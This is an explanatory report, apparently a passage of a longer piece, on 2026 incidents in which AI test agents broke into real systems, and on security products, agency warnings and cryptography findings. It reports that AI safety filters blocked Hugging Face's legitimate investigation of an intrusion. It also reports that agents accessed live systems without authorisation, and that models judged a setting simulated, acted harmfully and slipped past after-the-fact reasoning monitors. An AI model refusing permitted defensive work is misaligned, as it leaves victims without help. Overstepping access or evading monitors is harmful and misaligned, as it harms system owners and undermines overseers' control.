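Whatever the courts decide, most of the responsibility lies with the developers. They trained the models, reduced or removed safeguards for the tests and had the records that could have revealed the problem. Irregular shares some responsibility for the tests it built, but Anthropic said it was making repairs as if it were solely responsible. The UK's AI Security Institute bears more responsibility in a separate case, because its researchers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorised actions.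 The institute found no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

An accidental break-in can cost the victim almost as much as a deliberate one. If an AI company's test agent got into the food wholesaler's accounts server, the wholesaler would still have to change its passwords, check its backups and perhaps warn its customers. It would not face a ransom demand, and if the AI company noticed the break-in and reported it, the company could use its logs to tell the wholesaler exactly what the agent had taken.

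The developer may also be unable to pay for a very large accident. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the worst harm that AI might cause. None of the known break-ins came close to that scale. Still, a large buyer should ask how much of its losses a supplier would cover if the supplier's agent damaged the buyer's systems.

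### Whether to trust them with security

A buyer could reasonably conclude that companies whose models break into other people's systems should not be protecting customers' systems. The best evidence for this view is that both companies sell products meant to find security problems quickly, yet were slow to notice their own. OpenAI took almost two months to connect the first signs in May with a serious problem, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in.

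A more favourable view is that the incidents demonstrated real skill and led to better safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in shows skill, because the agents found unknown flaws in a technology company's live systems. Greg Brockman made this argument when he said that defenders should have the same abilities. Anthropic's cases are much weaker evidence of skill. In the three it described in July, Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the break-ins probably had more to do with the victims' security than with Claude's ability.

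The companies have some evidence that their safeguards work. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT. It also said that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight during the investigation, so this may overstate how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of incident.

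In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is far too high for an agent with access to a live network. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real system.

Anthropic's monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the reasoning led them to treat it as not real. This weakness matters to OpenAI too, since it relies heavily on the same kind of monitoring. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.

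Anthropic says the safeguards on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. But approved customers use Mythos 5, the most powerful version, without those safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still preparing safety practices for them. They therefore have less protection from this kind of accident than ordinary Claude users.

Even rare accidents become likely when agents run often enough. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If a company tested 1,000 customers' systems once a week, it would run 52,000 tests a year and could expect about two break-ins at that rate. A commercial product could have a much lower rate because it would have more safeguards, or a higher one because a penetration-testing agent needs access to live systems.

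The incidents are a stronger reason for caution about OpenAI's Daybreak Red Team than about Claude Security. Claude Security is a code scanner that would read the wholesaler's invoice page and suggest a patch, so it has few opportunities to attack anyone. Daybreak Red Team has many more because it is an agent that tests the live website. A company that wants such a test could have the agent attack a private copy of the website, on a network that the company itself has cut off from everything else.

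### When the victim needed help

Hugging Face's response also exposed a problem with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Its staff first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own computers. The analysis would usually take days, but the model helped them finish it in hours, and no stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare a model of their own before an attack.

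This should worry the AI companies commercially. A business under attack is willing to pay a great deal for help, yet Hugging Face got what it needed from a free model. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme, which may solve the problem for Hugging Face. The wholesaler would still have to apply before an attack, because even Anthropic's two-day target for its basic tier is too slow once an intruder is in a company's servers.

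### What rivals and governments did

By 24 July, AI executives were calling on OpenAI to release more details about the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed several ways in which its own incidents were different. Axios reported that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. Switching to another large AI developer would therefore not necessarily remove the risk.

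Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), responded to the Hugging Face incident by pointing out the opportunities and risks of more capable agents. The government responded more firmly after its own system was involved, ordering departments to urgently review the security of outdated computers (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, found that the breach had exposed gaps in the country's defences and prompted calls for stronger AI regulation. The security review and the calls for regulation both make sense, since the portal should have been harder to enter and OpenAI should have controlled its agent.

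The British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on AI development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A treaty would affect the companies much more than an apology or a hearing, but would take years to negotiate.

### Effects on sales and access

The clearest commercial effect of the break-ins was delay. OpenAI postponed releasing its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training and cybersecurity tests. Both companies nevertheless released new security products in the autumn.

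There is little sign that customers left because of the break-ins. Modal hosted one of the applications that OpenAI's agents entered, but by September it was using AI labs' models for its own security work. Hugging Face accepted OpenAI's help. These are only two companies, and both work in AI, so more cautious customers, such as banks, might have reacted differently.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, just after it disclosed its incidents. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to stronger competition, unpopular models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, and perhaps the season. He also thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI, whose break-in was better known. If customers had been punishing companies for these incidents, OpenAI should have suffered more. But the revenue figures cover all of Anthropic's business, so a loss of security customers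 might not show up in them.

Anthropic lost government business in 2026 because of a dispute over how its technology could be used, not because of the break-ins. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to allow uses for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic didn't disclose any of the break-ins until months later.

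## What governments and industry warn of, and how far to trust the sellers

Cybersecurity agencies in five countries warned in 2026 that AI hacking would get much worse within months. More than 100 organisations, many of which sell protection, gave the same warning. A buyer such as the food wholesaler has to decide how much of this is expert judgement and how much is salesmanship. The agencies are easier to trust, because they sell nothing and can read secret intelligence.

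### The agencies' warnings

On 22 June, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes alliance told business leaders that AI would soon transform hacking and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They thought the leading models would exceed the industry's own expectations.

The agencies' forecast is hard to judge because they cited no data and did not say what would count as a transformation. It has held up well on AI's hacking skill. Just over five months later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The forecast is less certain on harm, since the mass attacks that people feared after the PHP leak apparently did not happen.

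The six agencies that signed also share intelligence closely and may all have relied on the same few reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate judgements would be.

Their advice makes the warning more credible. They told companies to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten control of logins and practise responding to a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new. They also recommended using AI for defence, but wrote that success "will not come from having the most tools", a point that companies selling tools have little reason to make.

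Britain's NCSC gives more detail about how it reaches its judgements. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, according to its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The classified intelligence is the main reason to listen to the agency, but outsiders cannot check it. Some of the industry knowledge may come from the AI companies themselves.

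The agency does make some checkable forecasts. In November it predicted that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80% to 90%. If no such attack comes to light by then, that will count against the NCSC, although investigators could miss the AI's part in one.

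The NCSC's annual review, published the same day, was less dramatic. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber war* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency's main concern is that AI could speed up existing methods, leaving organisations with weak defences and outdated technology especially vulnerable. In May 2025, the NCSC had predicted that the gap between organisations that could keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that could not would grow over two years. The attacks of 2026 fit this view, since many relied on old passwords and unpatched systems.

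### The open letter of 27 August

OpenAI and the other signatories of its August letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, similarly predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and said defenders had a "limited window" to prepare. They gave no figures or sources for this.

They asked every organisation to treat security as urgently as a live incident and put only critical business operations ahead of it. They said security companies should test their defences continuously against the best models and help operators of essential services install the tools. They also asked governments to pay for protection when a hospital or water utility cannot, and to widen trusted access. They wanted AI companies to provide models, money, training and practical help.

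Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, pointed out that the letter's signatories set no deadlines and made no commitments or specific investments. A company could sign without spending anything, so its signature is weak evidence of how worried it was. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that the letter came out one day after OpenAI's full technical report on the Hugging Face break-in.

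A week later, OpenAI did name a sum when it announced its $1 billion programme for defenders. But the programme subsidises the use of OpenAI's own models, which cost the company less to run than it charges for them. If half the pledge went on access to the models, and each dollar of access cost OpenAI 40 cents to provide, that half would cost $200 million instead of $500 million.

Many signatories would earn money if readers followed the letter's advice. Peterson writes in *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that the security company Sophos signed because it valued openness and shared responsibility. Sophos also builds OpenAI's models into its services. CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft, which also signed, all sell security products.

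Visa and Mastercard are more persuasive names on the list in The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), because payment companies probably stand to lose far more from hacking than they could earn by selling protection. But Mastercard owns Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, so it is a seller as well as a buyer.

Some of the letter's advice goes against the AI labs' immediate commercial interest. The signatories told organisations to use cheaper models for most of the work and save the strongest for the hardest problems. They also wanted security companies to measure progress by how many organisations they protect and whether fixes work. If OpenAI and Anthropic published both measures for their own products, buyers would learn more than they do from the letter.

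### The defender's window

The "limited window" is an argument as well as a slogan. Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, set it out at length. It depends on four premises:

1. Advanced attack skill will soon spread to many more people.
2. Defenders who already have strong models can find flaws before attackers do.
3. Software makers and users will fix those flaws in time.
4. Giving defenders these models helps them more than it helps attackers.

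There is good evidence that attack skill is spreading. Vapor Panda ran its campaign mostly on DeepSeek, and copies of Artex stayed in circulation after its developer withdrew it. Brockman said the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the leading ones, although nobody has published a direct comparison of the two on AISI's hardest network.

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, which fits his forecast that a new open-weight model would make the threat grow faster. But the model may have contributed little to the rise, since hackers were already misusing Artex in August.

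In April, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that hostile groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). That fits awkwardly with the idea of a window, because if she is right, the window had already closed for companies with weak defences. The wholesaler's old website component was at risk from ordinary criminals well before Astra existed, though the makers of a well-protected browser had more time.

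Defenders can often find flaws first. In the PHP case, researchers using AI were two months ahead of the earliest known attack attempt. Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause on the same day, which suggests that people with similar tools tend to find similar flaws. If so, defenders' fixes will remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found, which supports Brockman's argument, but a defender's lead may be short.

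Brockman gives the example of his personal website, where a public OpenAI model took about 15 minutes to find 13 problems, such as an outdated code library and settings that let other people forge emails from him. He thought many of them were probably harmless on their own. The model then fixed the problems in about an hour.

Few companies could fix their systems so easily. Brockman's site is a set of static pages that has one owner and takes no orders. The wholesaler has to keep taking orders while it changes a website that depends on a 15-year-old stock system. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported in the open-source projects that Anthropic's models searched.

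To see how much repairs matter, suppose attackers will eventually be able to find 1,000 equally dangerous flaws. If defenders find 700 of them first, makers patch 30% of those before attackers catch up, and 80% of machines receive the patches, that removes about 17% of the danger (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8).

| Case | Flaws defenders find first | Share patched in time | Machines updated | Danger removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
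| Starting case | 700 | 30% | 80% | 17% |
| Defenders find every flaw | 1,000 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Makers patch twice as many | 700 | 60% | 80% | 34% |

Doubling the share of flaws that makers patch would do more good here than even a perfect model for finding them. The calculation also leaves out the fact that attackers study patches, so a machine that never installs updates may be worse off than if nobody had looked for the flaw.

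The claim that access helps defenders more than attackers is harder to test. Vetting keeps most criminals away from the least restricted models, and the attackers in the best-documented case of 2026 mainly used another company's model. But hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025, criminals steal companies' AI accounts, and neither lab publishes how often approved users misuse its models. The claim also doesn't cover accidents such as the labs' own break-ins.

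Brockman's argument therefore applies most to organisations such as the Linux developers and browser makers, which can repair software for millions of people at once. It gives the wholesaler more reason to install updates quickly than to buy a model. Brockman hopes that AI will eventually write far more secure code and prove it secure. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries show that part of this is possible, but they don't help with the old software companies run now.

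### Whether the labs exaggerate, worsen or profit from the danger

OpenAI and Anthropic sell protection against a danger that their technology helps create. Dotan and colleagues described customers as "buying solutions from the people who caused the problem", and thought the panicky climate in September was good for sales. This complaint combines three accusations: that the labs exaggerate the danger, add to it and gain from it. The evidence differs greatly between the three.

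OpenAI and Anthropic may be exaggerating the threat of AI hacking, because alarm helps them sell security products and attract investors. Bruce Schneier raised a similar suspicion about Project Glasswing, and outsiders still cannot check most of Anthropic's findings.

The usual reply is that independent agencies issue similar warnings. How much this should reassure a buyer depends on how often each source would raise a false alarm. Suppose the wholesaler's managers think there is a 50% chance that AI hacking will get much worse. If the labs would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, their warning should raise that estimate only to 60%. If an agency would warn 80% of the time when the danger is real and only 20% of the time when it isn't, its warning alone should raise the estimate to 80%. Both warnings together would raise it to about 86% if they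 were independent.

Government warnings are only partly independent of the companies that sell the models. Agencies learn about new models from those companies, and OpenAI drew on conversations with national security experts when it wrote its action plan in April. But governments also have their own evidence, such as AISI's tests of the models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several.

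The companies have also underestimated the danger. Brockman admitted that the Hugging Face break-in showed OpenAI had misjudged its models' real-world hacking ability. The admission embarrassed OpenAI and delayed a release, though it could also serve as advertising. On the evidence so far, the labs have not greatly exaggerated what their models can do. There is more reason to doubt their implied claim that AI products are what most customers need.

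The accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic add to the danger is stronger. In its coverage of the letter, CPO Magazine called OpenAI "perhaps most directly responsible" for the change in the threat, because of the Hugging Face break-in. Hackers have used Claude, and both companies' models have attacked outsiders by accident. Other developers also learn from what the leading labs publish and sell.

The labs' supporters reply that others would build such models anyway. DeepSeek's part in Vapor Panda's campaign shows that attackers already have alternatives, which would remain if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work tomorrow. But the labs' work may still have sped up the arrival of stronger alternatives. If it did so by six months, defenders lost that much time to prepare.

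The argument for a defender's window assumes that a few months matter, so anyone who accepts it has to take that loss of time seriously. The labs could answer that their models also let defenders do more each month. That is a fair answer for organisations that have access to the models and can make repairs quickly, but a small water utility with neither advantage would probably have preferred the extra time.

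The labs stand to gain financially. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was promoting the company's security products in September. Their warnings could still be true, since security companies have long made money from real dangers. But unlike the labs, those companies did not usually build the tools that made the danger worse.

The effect of this interest is clearest in the remedies. At least seven of the ten steps Brockman recommends to defenders involve an AI tool, while none of the five practical actions on the Five Eyes list requires one. Brockman acknowledges that OpenAI has competitors and says that older protections, such as separating networks and patching safely, will matter more than ever. Still, a company that took its priorities from a lab would probably spend more on AI and less on replacing old equipment than one that followed the agencies.

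### Weaknesses in cryptography

A different kind of warning in December concerned the mathematics that keeps internet traffic secret. When a shop logs in to the wholesaler's website, encryption stops anyone along the way from reading the password. RSA, one widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. It is easy to find that 3,233 is 53 × 61, but no publicly known method can do the same for the 617-digit numbers in common use in a realistic time on an ordinary computer.

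A powerful enough quantum computer, which would calculate using the physics of very small particles, could solve this problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods based on different mathematics.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA still told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the government's push. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes Edoardo Persichetti,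 a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, calling such a warning "quite rare".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the methods involved or explain how they found the weaknesses.

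A weakness in an encryption method can be important even if it doesn't let anyone read a message. Suppose an attacker needs 2^128 steps to break a method, and a discovery cuts that to 2^110. The attack is now more than 260,000 times faster, but at a trillion steps a second it would still take about 41 trillion years. Even so, mathematicians would trust the method less, because one shortcut often leads to another.

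VandeHei, citing unnamed sources, reports that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is more alarming than the joint statement. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly to the new methods.

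Outsiders can check very little of this. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST's only statement named no methods and that the academics who know the details have apparently promised to keep them secret. The most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers understandably distrust, since the agency's job includes breaking codes as well as protecting them.

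The companies' plans are better evidence than their statements. OpenAI and Anthropic say they will move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. A presidential order from June gives US agencies until 2030 and 2031 to move their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. A company is unlikely to bring forward such a large and tedious job just for publicity. But neither lab has finished, and a company about to sell shares may benefit from appearing to have models powerful enough to worry the NSA.

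The hurry makes sense even if a working attack is years away, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. An organisation keeps producing vulnerable messages until it changes its encryption, so the danger period is the time that change takes plus the time the information must stay secret. If the change takes three years and contracts must stay secret for five, an attack within eight years could expose some of them. Cutting the change to six months shortens the danger period to five and a half years.

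Anthropic had separately published AI-assisted research on 30 November on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind much of post-quantum encryption. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. The NSA's guidance still recommends the lattice-based standards, so organisations are moving from methods with undisclosed weaknesses to newer ones that mathematicians have studied for less time. That is probably the right choice, but they should make sure they can change methods again without rebuilding everything.

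The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter and that none of the parties had confirmed the request at the time.

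VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every lab agreed. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The labs did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping with new attacks.

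The labs cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, in support of their position. She accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a weakness and welcomes cooperation with security agencies, but she objects to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

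Goldwasser discloses a commercial interest. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells tools for computing on encrypted data. Most such tools use lattice mathematics, so her company gains if customers remain confident in lattices. This interest is a reason to check her reassurances about Anthropic's lattice research against other experts' views, but it has little bearing on her argument about slowing research.

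The joint statement contains some of the best support for that argument. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could do the same, and a pause in America would not stop it. But theft, which the officials fear, is a different problem. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to find a weakness alone but only four with stolen notes, while defenders need nine months to change their encryption. The defenders would finish three months early if nothing were stolen, but a theft would leave them exposed for five months.

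Better security for the findings would reduce that risk while letting researchers keep looking for other weaknesses, which defenders also need to know about. The NSA's reported request would have let a small team continue that work. Goldwasser would probably object that a small secret team cannot replace open review by hundreds of experts. She would be right in the long run, but while organisations are still changing their encryption, a small team with good security seems a reasonable compromise.
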